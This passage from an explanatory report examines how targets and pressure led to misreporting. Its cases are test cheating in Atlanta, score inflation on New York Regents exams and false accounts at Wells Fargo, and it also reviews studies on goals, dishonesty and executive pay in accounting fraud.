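The investigators' list of 38 principals includes some who took part in cheating and others who only should have known about it, so it can't be read as a count of principals who ordered cheating. A high erasure rate also doesn't prove that the classroom teacher cheated. The investigators stressed that other staff had changed some teachers' papers without the teachers' knowledge.

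Superintendent Beverly Hall ran the district for 12 years. Each year, every school received targets based mainly on test scores. At an annual gathering called Convocation, staff from schools that met at least 70 per cent of their targets sat on the main floor, with the best performers nearest the stage, while the rest sat in the bleachers. Staff at successful schools received praise and sometimes bonuses, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reported. A national association named Hall superintendent of the year in 2009, partly because of the scores, according to Education Week (2011).

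Reporting cheating could lead to punishment. The first person to tell the investigators about the cheating had reported it to his superiors months earlier. They had quickly cleared the people he accused and reprimanded him. The Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011) named pressure to meet targets as the primary cause of the cheating and said the district had ignored clear warnings since the winter of 2005–06.

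Within a single school, it could be harder to tell whether leaders or teachers drove the cheating. At University Community Academy, a classroom proctor said the principal had told staff to meet the federal progress standard "by any means necessary". The principal denied putting pressure on teachers. One teacher there confessed to giving pupils answers, and the investigators thought that pressure from the principal and pressure she put on herself may both have played a part. The principal had hired her knowing that she had been accused of breaking test rules at a previous school, so she might have cheated even without pressure from him.

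At Parks Middle School, the evidence came closer to showing an order to cheat. The district's investigator concluded in 2006 that there had been cheating on a writing test, and there was evidence that the principal may have been involved in making pupils change their answers. Hall took no action and kept presenting the school as a model. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described a bargain in which the principal produced the scores she wanted and she rewarded and protected him. Hall said years later that she had never heard anything bad about the school.

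### What Hall knew

The investigators concluded that Hall "either knew or should have known" about the cheating. This leaves open whether she knowingly let it continue and took the credit, or was negligent in not knowing about it. They did not find that she had told anyone to change an answer.

The investigators had some evidence for the more serious accusation. Besides the Parks case, an expert the district had hired wrote that cheating was one possible explanation for large gains, and Hall deleted his report from her computer. The investigators also found that she had falsely certified to the state that the district had followed the testing rules.

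The district's general counsel told them that one of her main duties was to provide Hall with "deniability". This could support either side. A superintendent whose lawyer keeps bad news from her may not know what is happening in a particular school, but it is hard to see why she would want that protection unless she suspected something. Blaze Media's *Culture of Corruption* (2011) reported that Hall denied, through her attorney, that she knew or should have known about the cheating.

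A grand jury indicted Hall in 2013. She died in March 2015 before she was tried, so there is no verdict on what she knew. A month later a jury convicted most of the defendants who stood trial, including three regional directors who supervised principals. The convictions established criminal guilt among middle managers and frontline staff, but not that the orders came from the top. The judge, Jerry Baxter, defended his stiff sentences in Education Week's *A Cheating Scandal Rocked Atlanta* (2017), saying the cheating had "robbed a lot of kids" of resources.

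Hall's regime cannot be the whole explanation, because investigators found similar misconduct in at least one other Georgia district, where the authorities chose not to prosecute. But in Atlanta, senior leaders set the targets, warnings were ignored and a whistle-blower was punished. Together, these facts make a strong case that staff across the district misreported scores under pressure. Principals probably directed the misreporting in some schools.

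### New York: lifted over the pass mark

New York's Regents exams are state tests that high-school students must pass to graduate. A score of 55 out of 100 was enough for the lowest diploma and 65 for a better one, until the state phased out the lower standard for most students. For years, teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, including the essays.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million of these exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. The scores bunched at both 55 and 65.

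To measure the manipulation, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out scores near the pass marks, and used the curve to predict how many exams should have received those scores. In an invented example with a pass mark of 65, the curve predicts 100 exams scoring 60 to 64 and 20 scoring exactly 65, but the real counts are 50 and 68. That is 50 fewer exams than predicted below the pass mark and 48 more at it. The average of these two differences, 49, estimates how many exams teachers pushed over the pass mark. Dividing 49 by the 120 exams predicted for scores of 60 to 65 gives a manipulation rate of 41 per cent.

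Scores were altered on 44 per cent of exams close to a pass mark, or about 6 per cent of all exams. No significant group of schools had a rate near zero.

Honest correction of marking errors does not explain the bunching of scores at the pass mark. The state required schools to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but teachers corrected only the errors that had cost students marks, and where the scoring allowed it, they added just enough points to reach the pass mark. Scores on the city's tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, showed no bunching.

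### Testing whether pressure was the cause

If pressure from above caused the manipulation, it should have been more common where schools or teachers had more to lose. Dee and colleagues tested this with four comparisons, measuring manipulation as the share of exams near a pass mark that teachers had pushed over it.

| Comparison | Higher stakes | Lower stakes |
|---|---|---|
| After or before federal and city schemes for rating schools | 42.4% | 60.0% |
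| Schools that had missed or met the federal progress standard the year before | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Schools that the city had graded D or F, or A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Schools with or without a bonus scheme for staff | 41.3% | 44.2% |

The bonus comparison is the most convincing because a randomised experiment determined which schools could earn the money. Eligible schools received up to $3,000 per unionised staff member if they met a target that depended partly on Regents pass rates. Their teachers manipulated slightly fewer scores than teachers at other schools.

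The bonus may have been too weak to change anything. It depended on the whole school's results and on other measures such as attendance, and an earlier evaluation by the economist Roland Fryer found that the scheme did not raise achievement either. Dee and colleagues limit their conclusion to incentives as New York City used them in those years. Still, a weak bonus would not explain why manipulation was already common before the rating schemes existed.

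The researchers also checked whether the practice depended on particular teachers. If principals had been directing it, rates should have been similar across subjects within a school, and they mostly weren't. The exception was the two history exams, which the same group of social studies teachers probably marked. A department's rate also persisted when its teachers stayed, and the researchers estimated that the link between its earlier and later rates almost disappeared when all its teachers changed. This is unusually good evidence about who was responsible because it separates the teachers' influence from the school's.

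The researchers think teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing. They reached this explanation by ruling out others and say they cannot settle the matter. They had no records of who marked each paper, so they could not study individual markers or their motives. Teachers altered scores nearly as much on optional exams in subjects such as physics, so they were not only trying to get students through high school.

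Dee and colleagues estimate that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 percentage points, apparently because some students no longer had to go back and learn the basics. Among students with scores close to a pass mark, teachers were less likely to help those who were Black or Hispanic, and those with poor behaviour or attendance.

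### How far the New York result generalises

The Regents exams are the strongest evidence in these cases for independent misreporting. There is no sign of an order, and manipulation did not increase with any of the pressures the researchers could measure. The state's leaders were still partly responsible, because the state let schools mark their own students' exams and told them to review scores just below a cutoff. A state official also acknowledged in 2011 that the department had known about the odd score pattern for some time.

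An early version of the research found similar manipulation across New York State, and Dee and colleagues cite a Swedish study that found teachers inflating scores around grade cut-offs. They also cite evidence that some teachers in southern Italy distorted results by shirking when they copied out answer sheets. That would also be independent misreporting, but not motivated by kindness.

A wish to help is a plausible motive only when the false figure helps someone the record-keeper cares about. A teacher who adds two points to an essay may save a student from repeating a course, but a hospital scheduler who hides a 50-day wait does not help the patient. The New York finding is therefore of little use in explaining false waiting times. It is more relevant to other figures that determine what happens to someone the record-keeper knows, such as school grades.

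### Removing the opportunity

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the bunching in Regents scores. That May the state's Board of Regents banned schools from re-marking exam papers. Between June 2010 and June 2011, the share of scores near the 65 mark that were manipulated fell from 73 to 17 per cent at schools that would later pilot central marking, and from 62 to 13 per cent at other schools.

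The pilot then sent papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. In June 2012 manipulation in the pilot schools was indistinguishable from zero, while elsewhere it was still 12 per cent. A year later the whole city used central marking, and manipulation had disappeared. Students still needed 65 to graduate, so teachers had as much reason to help them as before. Because the ban on re-marking came first, nobody knows whether central marking would have worked alone.

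Suspicious erasures also fell in Atlanta. At University Community Academy, the share of flagged classes dropped from 25 per cent in 2009 to 4 per cent in 2010. The state had produced its erasure analysis in February 2010, and staff who knew that the state was counting erasures had good reason to stop altering answers. A change of leader does not explain the drop, because Hall remained superintendent until 2011.

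Cheating in Chicago was also less common where it was harder, although this evidence does not come from an experiment. Teachers of mixed-grade classes, who had to handle two versions of the test, were 65 per cent less likely to cheat. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary security measures could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost.

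None of the three cities removed the incentive to cheat while leaving the opportunity in place, so the cases cannot show whether that would have worked. Adding an incentive made cheating worse in Chicago, but cheating occurred there well before Vallas raised the stakes. In the mid-1980s a researcher retested pupils at 23 suspect Chicago schools under tighter conditions, and they did much worse than pupils at 17 comparison schools.

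Taking away the opportunity to cheat can stop the cheating without revealing who was behind it. Once the test papers leave the school, a principal can no longer arrange for answers to be changed, and a sympathetic teacher can no longer add marks to an essay.

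## Sales targets and false accounts at Wells Fargo

Unlike the New York teachers, bankers who secretly open accounts in customers' names cannot be trying to help those customers, so the motive must lie inside the bank. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, staff opened as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had not authorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank agreed in 2016 to pay regulators $185 million. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years, and its leaders had long blamed the problem entirely on them.

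Two later inquiries blamed people much higher up. In April 2017 the board's independent directors published Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, for which the law firm Shearman & Sterling interviewed 100 people. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought a case against five former executives. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* sets out allegations, which most of the accused contested.

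### From eight products per household to a daily quota

Wells Fargo's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank. Carrie Tolstedt ran it from 2007 and reported for most of that time to the chief executive, John Stumpf. Wells Fargo prided itself on "cross-selling", which means selling more products to existing customers. It told investors the number of products per household, and by 2002 it was aiming for eight, under the slogan "Going for Gr-Eight".

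Tolstedt and her head of finance, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for the sales goals. Each year's goal was the previous year's sales plus growth. According to the OCC, when one manager proposed growth of 4 per cent in 2002, Tolstedt asked for 10 to 15 per cent.

A Wells Fargo branch that reported false sales pushed up its own next target, because the bank included those sales in the base for growth. Soviet planning had a similar ratchet effect, in which meeting one target raised the next. Suppose a branch can honestly sell 1,000 products a year and has a target of 1,100. It meets the target with 100 false sales. If the bank then asks for 10 per cent growth each year, the branch needs 210 false sales to meet the next target of 1,210, and 331 the year after.

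Wells Fargo's directors found that people in the division often called the goals "50/50 plans", because leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. The goals passed from regions to districts and branches, and managers at each level ranked their subordinates against one another. A daily "Motivator" report showed the rankings, and each banker had a scorecard that managers could check at any time. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 for the quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800.

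Every January the bank raised the daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January. In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report the number of sales. Employees could also lose their jobs for missing the goals. The OCC alleges that the bank dismissed about 8,520 employees for poor sales performance between 2011 and late 2016, which is more than it dismissed for cheating over nearly the same period.

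### How staff opened the accounts

Employees could most easily open false accounts for existing customers, because the bank already had their details. According to the OCC's charges, the bank's computers did not require evidence that the customer had agreed.

At one time a banker received credit for a new account only if it contained at least $100. Some bankers therefore moved money from the customer's real account into the new one and then moved it back, which the bank called "simulated funding". Others briefly deposited their own money. Staff also replaced customers' phone numbers or email addresses with false ones so that the bank could not survey them about the service. Five relatives of one branch manager had 81 accounts between them, including 24 in her teenage daughter's name.

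Nobody knows the true number of false accounts. The consultancy PwC searched the bank's records from May 2011 to July 2015 for signs of simulated funding, and found about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised. That count will include some genuine accounts, whose customers moved the money themselves. Lawyers for the former executives have criticised the method, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. But the search did not cover the years before 2011, and the bank had been dealing with false sales since at least 2002.

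The false accounts made little difference to the cross-selling ratio that investors saw. The OCC alleges that they inflated the ratio and helped the share price. But when the directors' consultants removed every account and credit card that PwC had identified as suspect or unfunded, the ratio, which was a little over six, fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter. This calculation probably understates the effect, because it relied on the bank's own data and left in products that customers had agreed to but did not need. Even so, the figures that staff most needed to falsify were the sales counts their own managers used to judge them.

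### The bank's first account: one per cent of staff

By late 2013 Stumpf knew that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year, roughly 1 per cent of its employees, for breaking sales rules. He took this as good news because it seemed to mean the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney had sued the bank, he wrote to a colleague that some people had done wrong but the problem was "not systemic".

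Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's former risk officer, still defends a version of this view. She told American Banker that 5,300 dismissals in 6,000 branches came to less than one person per branch per year, and that Wells Fargo was no different from other banks. Her arithmetic is right, since the figures work out to about one dismissal per branch every six years.

There are other reasons to hold frontline staff responsible. The bank had trained them in its sales rules since 2002, and most of those it dismissed admitted breaking those rules. According to the OCC, a senior executive who read 19 complaints to the bank's ethics hotline in September 2016 thought at least half involved employees' greed as well as pressure.

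The 1 per cent figure counts only people who were caught. The OCC alleges that when the Community Bank resumed its computer searches for simulated funding in July 2014, about 30,000 employees a month showed suspicious activity. The bank sent only the most extreme 0.01 per cent of them for investigation, or about three people a month. Suspicious activity does not prove misconduct, and colleagues or customers could also report a banker. But the bank's head of investigations testified that a manager was almost certain to notice a missed goal, while the chance of catching a false account was very small. Cheating was therefore the safer choice for many bankers, as it was for the clerk in the parcel depot.

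Stumpf was also reassured by good results in the bank's customer surveys. Yet in the same May 2015 email he wrote that about two-thirds of the dismissals for gaming were for interfering with the bank's monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers. Some staff changed the numbers to keep unhappy customers out of the surveys.

### What the directors and the regulator concluded

Wells Fargo's directors traced the misconduct to the Community Bank's sales culture and performance management, which together pressured staff to sell products that customers did not want. They found that Tolstedt had resisted changing the sales goals and that she and Russ Anderson had kept information from the board. They thought the two had probably done so to deal with the problem in their own way, not to encourage it. They criticised Stumpf for acting too slowly. The board dismissed five senior executives of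 the division, including Tolstedt, and took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. The bank's management accepted the findings in a statement (Wells Fargo, 2017).

The directors' best evidence against the "few dishonest people" explanation is that misconduct rose and fell with the goals. As the goals became harder to reach, the number of people who left each quarter because of sales misconduct rose from 61 in spring 2007 to 447 at the end of 2013. It fell to 162 by early 2016, after the bank had eased the goals. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, then rose to over 95 per cent by 2016.

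Dismissals are a weak measure because they depend on how hard the bank looks for misconduct. According to the OCC, the Community Bank paused its computer searches from December 2013 until about July 2014 to limit dismissals, so some of the fall may reflect less searching. The share of funded accounts is more convincing. Bankers had a reason to inflate it, since by the end of 2013 the bank was using it to set their bonuses, but suspected cases of simulated funding were also falling from late 2013. However, press coverage and closer supervision began around the same time, so easing the goals may not have caused all of the improvement.

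The directors were also judging a scandal that had happened under their own board. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the result a "nominally" independent, in-house analysis and pointed out that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, had recommended voting against all four directors who supervised it. The directors were fairly gentle with the board. They stressed that the board first learned of the 5,300 dismissals in September 2016, but its audit committee had received accurate figures for two of those years that May, showing 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015.

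The OCC alleged that the executives had knowingly imposed unreasonable goals, ignored false accounts because the sales model was profitable, and designed the bank's controls to miss most of the misconduct. Stumpf testified that the problem had been systemic and agreed that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson bore significant responsibility for it. He had his own reasons to cooperate, since the OCC announced a settlement with him on the same day in January 2020 that it charged the others.

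### Who received warnings, and when

All but one of these warnings appear in the directors' findings. The letter of 2010 comes from the OCC's charges.

| Date | Who received the warning | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Stumpf and other managers | Almost an entire Colorado branch had gamed a sales campaign |
| August 2004 | The chief auditor of the time, a senior employment lawyer and personnel staff | Employees felt they could not meet the goals without cheating, and feared losing their jobs |
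| 2010 | Tolstedt and the general counsel, James Strother | An employee wrote that the goals had reached the point where staff had to cheat |
| 2011 | Stumpf | Dismissed staff from a Californian branch wrote that managers had condoned their conduct and that it was happening across the division |
| July 2012 | Senior internal auditors | The head of corporate security reported a rise in serious cases |
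| September 2012 | The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin | Regional managers described unrealistic goals and heavy sales pressure |
| October and December 2013 | The public | The *Los Angeles Times* reported false accounts and described the pressure on staff |
| February 2014 | The board | Management listed sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" |

The most useful warning came in a 2004 memorandum by an investigator at the bank, who counted 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. The investigator recommended that the bank reduce or abolish individual sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss employees who missed them. Two rival banks had already changed their incentives, and their dismissals for gaming had fallen considerably. The directors found no evidence that the memorandum reached Tolstedt. A task force sent her a summary of its work that December but left out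 the investigator's conclusions.

Tolstedt could see the danger without the memorandum. In an email to Stumpf that year, she wrote that a bank that rewarded staff on daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". In 2012 Raphaelson quoted to Loughlin the investor Charlie Munger's remark that high goals increase cheating. Both understood the risk in principle, but they regarded regional managers' complaints as attempts to negotiate easier goals.

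Senior people also blocked warnings from moving upwards. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told Loughlin in 2012 that the goals were unrealistic. Tolstedt then told her to stop talking to him. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the Community Bank had dismissed. Russ Anderson disputed the investigators' figures, and the presentation to the directors showed 230 instead of the much larger total for the division. Russ Anderson denies the OCC's allegation that she helped to mislead the board and the regulator.

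### Why the internal auditors did not stop it

Banks commonly describe their controls as three lines of defence: managers in the business, a central risk department, and internal auditors, who report to a committee of the board. Wells Fargo's internal auditors rated the Community Bank's controls on sales misconduct "Effective" in April 2011 and again in December 2013, the month of the second *Los Angeles Times* article.

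They reasoned that the bank's controls were working because it found cheats, investigated them and dismissed them. By that standard, a growing number of dismissals was no cause for alarm, and could even look like good detection. They did not ask why so many people were cheating, which they considered a question for the business. When they reviewed the branches' bonus schemes in 2012, they read the documents without interviewing any bankers, and decided that measures of service and quality balanced the emphasis on sales.

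The bank's auditors had also heard the explanation before. The chief auditor at the time received a copy of the 2004 memorandum, and the investigators who wrote it belonged to the audit department until 2012. When the head of corporate security sent his warning in July 2012, one auditor assumed that the security head was dealing with the matter himself. The auditors rated the Community Bank's culture "Strong" in both 2013 and 2014. The OCC also alleges that the chief auditor, David Julian, and Paul McLinko, who was responsible for auditing the Community Bank, received bonuses that depended partly on the bank's profits.

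The auditors argue that they checked what their job required. That may be true of each review separately, but everyone in the three lines of defence could say something similar. Wells Fargo's directors found that lawyers and personnel staff had also handled cases one at a time without adding them up.

### The cases against executives as they stand in 2026

Most of the executives settled. Stumpf paid $17.5 million and accepted a ban from banking, Strother paid $3.5 million, and Loughlin paid $1.25 million, according to American Banker. Raphaelson agreed to a ban and a $925,000 penalty, the OCC announced in September 2020. Tolstedt also accepted a ban and was the only executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and her sentence included six months of home confinement.

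Russ Anderson, Julian and McLinko fought the charges before an administrative law judge, who works within the regulator's system rather than in an ordinary court. In January 2025 the OCC announced final decisions against all three. It ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and banned her from banking, and ordered the two auditors to pay $8.5 million between them. They appealed to the federal courts.

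No federal court ruled on those appeals. In April 2025 the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, and issued orders governing their future conduct. Neither man admitted the allegations, as Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reported. In November 2025 the OCC replaced its order against Russ Anderson with a milder one, according to RegReport's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order* (2025). She paid nothing and may work in banking again if she shows the order to her employer.

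Russ Anderson regards this as vindication, and the OCC maintains that the evidence supported all its cases. Christopher McNeil, the now-retired judge who heard them, suggested to American Banker that the OCC settled because it did not expect support from the appeal courts, which were then limiting the powers of tribunals like his. The settlements therefore do not establish whether the auditors and the risk officer did what the OCC alleged. *Fed Board Prevails Over Ex-Wells Fargo Exec's Comp Fight* (Mejdrich, 2026) reported in July that, in a related dispute, a federal judge had upheld regulators' refusal to let a former executive receive a payout of more than $450,000.

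The most firmly established finding is that Tolstedt hid information from the regulator, because she pleaded guilty to doing so. Her plea does not establish that she told anyone to open a false account, and the directors did not find that she had.

### Branch, district and regional managers

Managers between the executives and the bankers may have directed the misconduct. Shearman & Sterling's lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that ended with an employee leaving. Bankers and junior supervisors often said their branch manager had directed the misconduct or had given them bad advice about what the rules allowed. Branch managers described pressure from their own superiors but rarely said anyone had told them to cheat. Only nine of the records contained an employee's accusation that a district manager, one level above the branch, had explicitly directed misconduct.

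The lawyers did not choose the records at random, and people under investigation have a reason to blame their superiors. But that motive alone would not explain why bankers accused their superiors more readily than branch managers did. It seems more likely that pressure came from high up and became instructions inside the branch. Some branch managers said they had opened false accounts to help their bankers reach their targets, so they also acted out of a kind of loyalty.

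Regional managers could ease or increase the pressure. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last to first in the bank's sales rankings within two years, using methods that included several calls a day about sales. One manager under her complained that district managers were teaching branches to open several accounts at once for customers who did not need them. Tolstedt held Conboy up as a model, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her techniques. Stevens, in contrast, spent years arguing for lower goals, and the board later credited managers who had done so.

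Shelley Freeman's move from Los Angeles to Florida allows a rough comparison. Witnesses described her as an aggressive sales manager. She ran Los Angeles until 2009 and then Florida until 2013. While she ran Los Angeles, customers there put money into a smaller share of new accounts than customers across the Community Bank. After she left, the Los Angeles share rose above the Community Bank average and stayed there. By September 2012, Florida's share had fallen to about 71 per cent, compared with 77 per cent across the Community Bank.

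This suggests that the manager mattered, but the bank was also introducing its sales culture to branches it had acquired in a merger with Wachovia, which could have lowered the Florida figure. Freeman wrote in 2012 that rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good, and apologised for having relied on them. Several witnesses said her successor in Los Angeles tried to improve the sales culture, yet his region became the centre of the simulated funding scandal in 2013. He was still working to goals that Tolstedt's team had set.

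### A sales unit where managers devised the deception

The Wells Fargo investigators had to reconstruct events from emails and the accounts of people defending themselves. *Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* (den Nieuwenboer, da Cunha and Treviño, 2017) draws on direct observation by one of the three researchers, who spent 15 months inside a sales unit at a large telecommunications company.

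Top managers had given the unit sales targets that its members knew they could not reach. The unit's own managers, who were paid on their teams' numbers, looked for weaknesses in how the company assessed sales and used them to make their teams appear successful. They then drew the sales staff into the scheme, partly by coercion. The company's leaders saw good figures and did not realise that their plan for the unit was failing.

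Executives at Wells Fargo set impossible sales targets and the rewards for meeting them, and middle managers responded dishonestly. This was directed misreporting for the sales staff and pressured misreporting for their managers. An investigator who looked only at the sales records would have blamed the staff who made them. Asking whether an executive had ordered the deception would have cleared the executives, who were among the people deceived but had created the pressure that led to it.

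The study covers a single unit, so it cannot show how often middle managers start such schemes. The unit resembled Wells Fargo in its unreachable targets and the role of its local managers. The main difference is what the leaders knew, because at Wells Fargo, Tolstedt and Stumpf had the dismissal figures and years of complaints.

### Whether a target is enough to make people lie

Most people at Wells Fargo worked under demanding targets, so it is impossible to say how many would have cheated without targets. An experiment can compare a group that has a target with one that doesn't, as Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) did in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*. They asked 154 students to make words from sets of letters in seven short rounds. The students then checked their own answers and reported how many words they had made, without knowing that the researchers could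 later check these reports against their actual work.

The researchers told one group to do its best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, and a third group the same goal with $2 for each round they reached it. About 10 per cent of the first group overstated their results at least once, compared with about 23 per cent of those with only a goal and 30 per cent of those with a goal and money. People were especially likely to lie when they had fallen just short of the goal, and such lies produce bunching.

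A goal therefore made lying more common among the students, even when only their pride was at stake. That fits the Wells Fargo records, in which employees often mentioned sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses, although the directors warned that these accounts might be partly self-serving. But some students lied without a goal, and about 70 per cent of those with both a goal and money at stake never lied.

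Leaders' influence is harder to isolate. Wells Fargo often promoted its best sellers, so a dishonest team with a dishonest manager might only reflect the kind of person the bank promoted. In *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, D'Adda and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by creating small firms in a laboratory and choosing their leaders at random. The firms competed, and members could raise their own firm's earnings by acting dishonestly, at a cost to all the firms. The researchers varied whether leaders could make statements to their group and whether they could decide how to share out financial rewards. Both affected followers' honesty, so managers' statements can matter as well as the financial incentives they set.

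Nobody in either experiment could lose a job for missing a goal or for lying, and lying could not lead to a criminal record, so the percentages cannot predict how many bankers would cheat. The students with a word goal also worked on it alone for a few minutes, whereas a Wells Fargo banker faced a new goal every working day, often beside colleagues who already knew how to meet it dishonestly.

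## Company accounts: executives, finance chiefs and division managers

Researchers can use company accounts to compare companies that pay their executives differently, which the Wells Fargo case alone does not allow. Thousands of listed companies publish their profits and their top executives' pay, and some of those profits later turn out to be false. If executives misreport for money, false accounts should be more common where executives gain more from a higher share price. Researchers have tested this many times and still disagree.

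### How researchers find false accounts

A restatement, in which a company withdraws published results and issues corrected ones, can be a sign of false accounts, though many restatements correct honest mistakes. Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, studied about 20,000 sets of annual results from 1992 to 2009. Companies later restated 13 per cent of them, but only 3 per cent for reasons connected with fraud or misreporting.

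Another sign is an enforcement release from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC publishes one when it accuses someone of accounting or auditing misconduct. Because its resources are limited, it probably pursues the most serious cases. A release is therefore stronger evidence than a restatement, but many guilty companies may never be named in one. Some researchers also count shareholder lawsuits as a sign.

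A different approach uses accruals, the part of profit not yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale that the customer hasn't paid for. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its circumstances, and treat the unexplained remainder as possible manipulation. This method does not depend on a regulator detecting a problem first. But accounting rules leave managers some discretion, so a large remainder may be lawful.

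These signs often point to different companies. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, counted 464 suspicious restatements, 464 lawsuits and 157 SEC cases between 2001 and 2005. Only 13 companies had all three in the same year. Some of the mismatch may arise because a lawsuit and a restatement about the same fraud can give different years for its start. Still, studies that use different signs may cover largely different companies.

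### How much an executive gains from a higher share price

Researchers usually measure an executive's incentive by delta, the change in the value of their shares and share options when the share price moves by 1 per cent. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its value rises with the share price.

Suppose a chief executive owns 1 million shares worth $20 each. A 1 per cent rise adds 20 cents to each share, or $200,000. The chief executive also has 500,000 options, each of which gains 60 cents when the share price rises by $1. The options add 500,000 × 0.6 × $0.20, or $60,000, so the delta, the total gain from a 1 per cent rise, is $260,000. A false profit figure that lifted the share price by 10 per cent would be worth roughly $2.6 million to the chief executive if nobody discovered it.

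### The dispute over chief executives' pay

Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, found that companies were more likely to misreport when the value of the chief executive's options was more sensitive to the share price. They did not find this link for shares, salary and bonuses, or long-term incentive payouts.

Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007), in *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, studied the many restatements at the end of the 1990s stock market bubble. Misstatements were much more likely when the chief executive had very large holdings of "in-the-money" options, which let the holder buy shares for less than the current price. The researchers argue that managers were trying to support the price of substantially overvalued shares.

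They also found more misstatements at companies that were raising new money, or whose loan agreements required enough profit to cover interest payments. Such a loan condition is a target from outside the company with a penalty for missing it, so a chief executive can be under pressure to misreport, much as a hospital manager or a banker can.

By 2010 at least ten studies had examined executives' share-based pay, and eight had found some link with manipulated accounts, though they differed on which kind of pay was responsible. *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008), for example, found more manipulation among chief executives with fewer shares and more options that were "out of the money", meaning using them would cost more than the shares were worth.

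### Why matching companies changes the answer

Larger companies and those with better growth prospects tend to give their chief executives stronger incentives through shares and options, and these companies may also be more likely to misreport for other reasons.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Five per cent of 1,000 fast-growing companies misreport, compared with 1 per cent of 1,000 slow-growing ones. Pay has no effect on misreporting in either group, but 800 of the fast-growing companies give their chief executive strong incentives, while only 200 of the slow-growing ones do.

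- Among the 1,000 companies with strong incentives, 40 fast-growing and 2 slow-growing ones misreport, making 42.
- Among the 1,000 with weak incentives, 10 fast-growing and 8 slow-growing ones misreport, making 18.

Strong incentives appear to more than double misreporting. If we compare fast-growing companies only with one another, the difference disappears.

Earlier researchers typically tried to address this problem by matching each misreporting company with a clean one of similar size in the same industry and year, then using a regression, a statistical formula, to adjust for other differences. The formula assumes that growth, for example, affects misreporting in the same regular way at every level of pay. If growth matters much more above a certain rate, the formula adjusts for only part of its effect, and researchers may wrongly attribute the rest to pay.

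Armstrong and colleagues avoided this assumption in their 2010 study. They predicted the strength of each chief executive's incentives from 19 characteristics, such as company size, debt, growth prospects and board make-up. They then formed 4,559 pairs of chief executives whose predicted incentives were similar but whose actual incentives differed, and counted how often the companies on each side of the pairs had misreported.

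The study found little evidence that stronger incentives led to more misreporting, and some that they led to less. In pairs of companies whose incentives differed by one step on a five-step scale, 119 companies with the stronger incentives had a suspicious restatement the following year, compared with 153 with the weaker ones. This may be because executives with large shareholdings also lose heavily if a scandal destroys the company's value.

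Pairing cannot remove differences that nobody has measured. A board might give more options to someone it knows to be a risk-taker, and risk-takers might also be readier to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues therefore calculated how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to make each result unconvincing. The group with the top fifth of incentives had 31 restatements the following year, and the next fifth had 55. A hidden difference that changed the odds of having the weaker incentives by a factor of 1.37 would be enough to make that result unconvincing. For SEC cases, the counts were 9 and 29, and a hidden difference would have to change the odds more than sixfold.

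The method does not explain the whole disagreement. When the researchers tried the traditional approach on their own data, they found little evidence of a link in either direction. When they used their pairing method on SEC cases from an earlier period, misreporting was more common among chief executives with the strongest incentives, although a hidden difference could more easily explain this result. So the period studied may matter as much as the statistical method. Their main sample covers the years around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened American rules on company reporting, and pay may have given executives a stronger incentive to misreport before then.

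### The reward for taking risks

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues offered another explanation for the conflicting results, based on the idea that misreporting is a gamble. According to research they cite, SEC enforcement costs companies an average of 38 per cent of their market value. A high delta increases both the gain from a successful fraud and the loss from an exposed one, so its overall effect could go either way.

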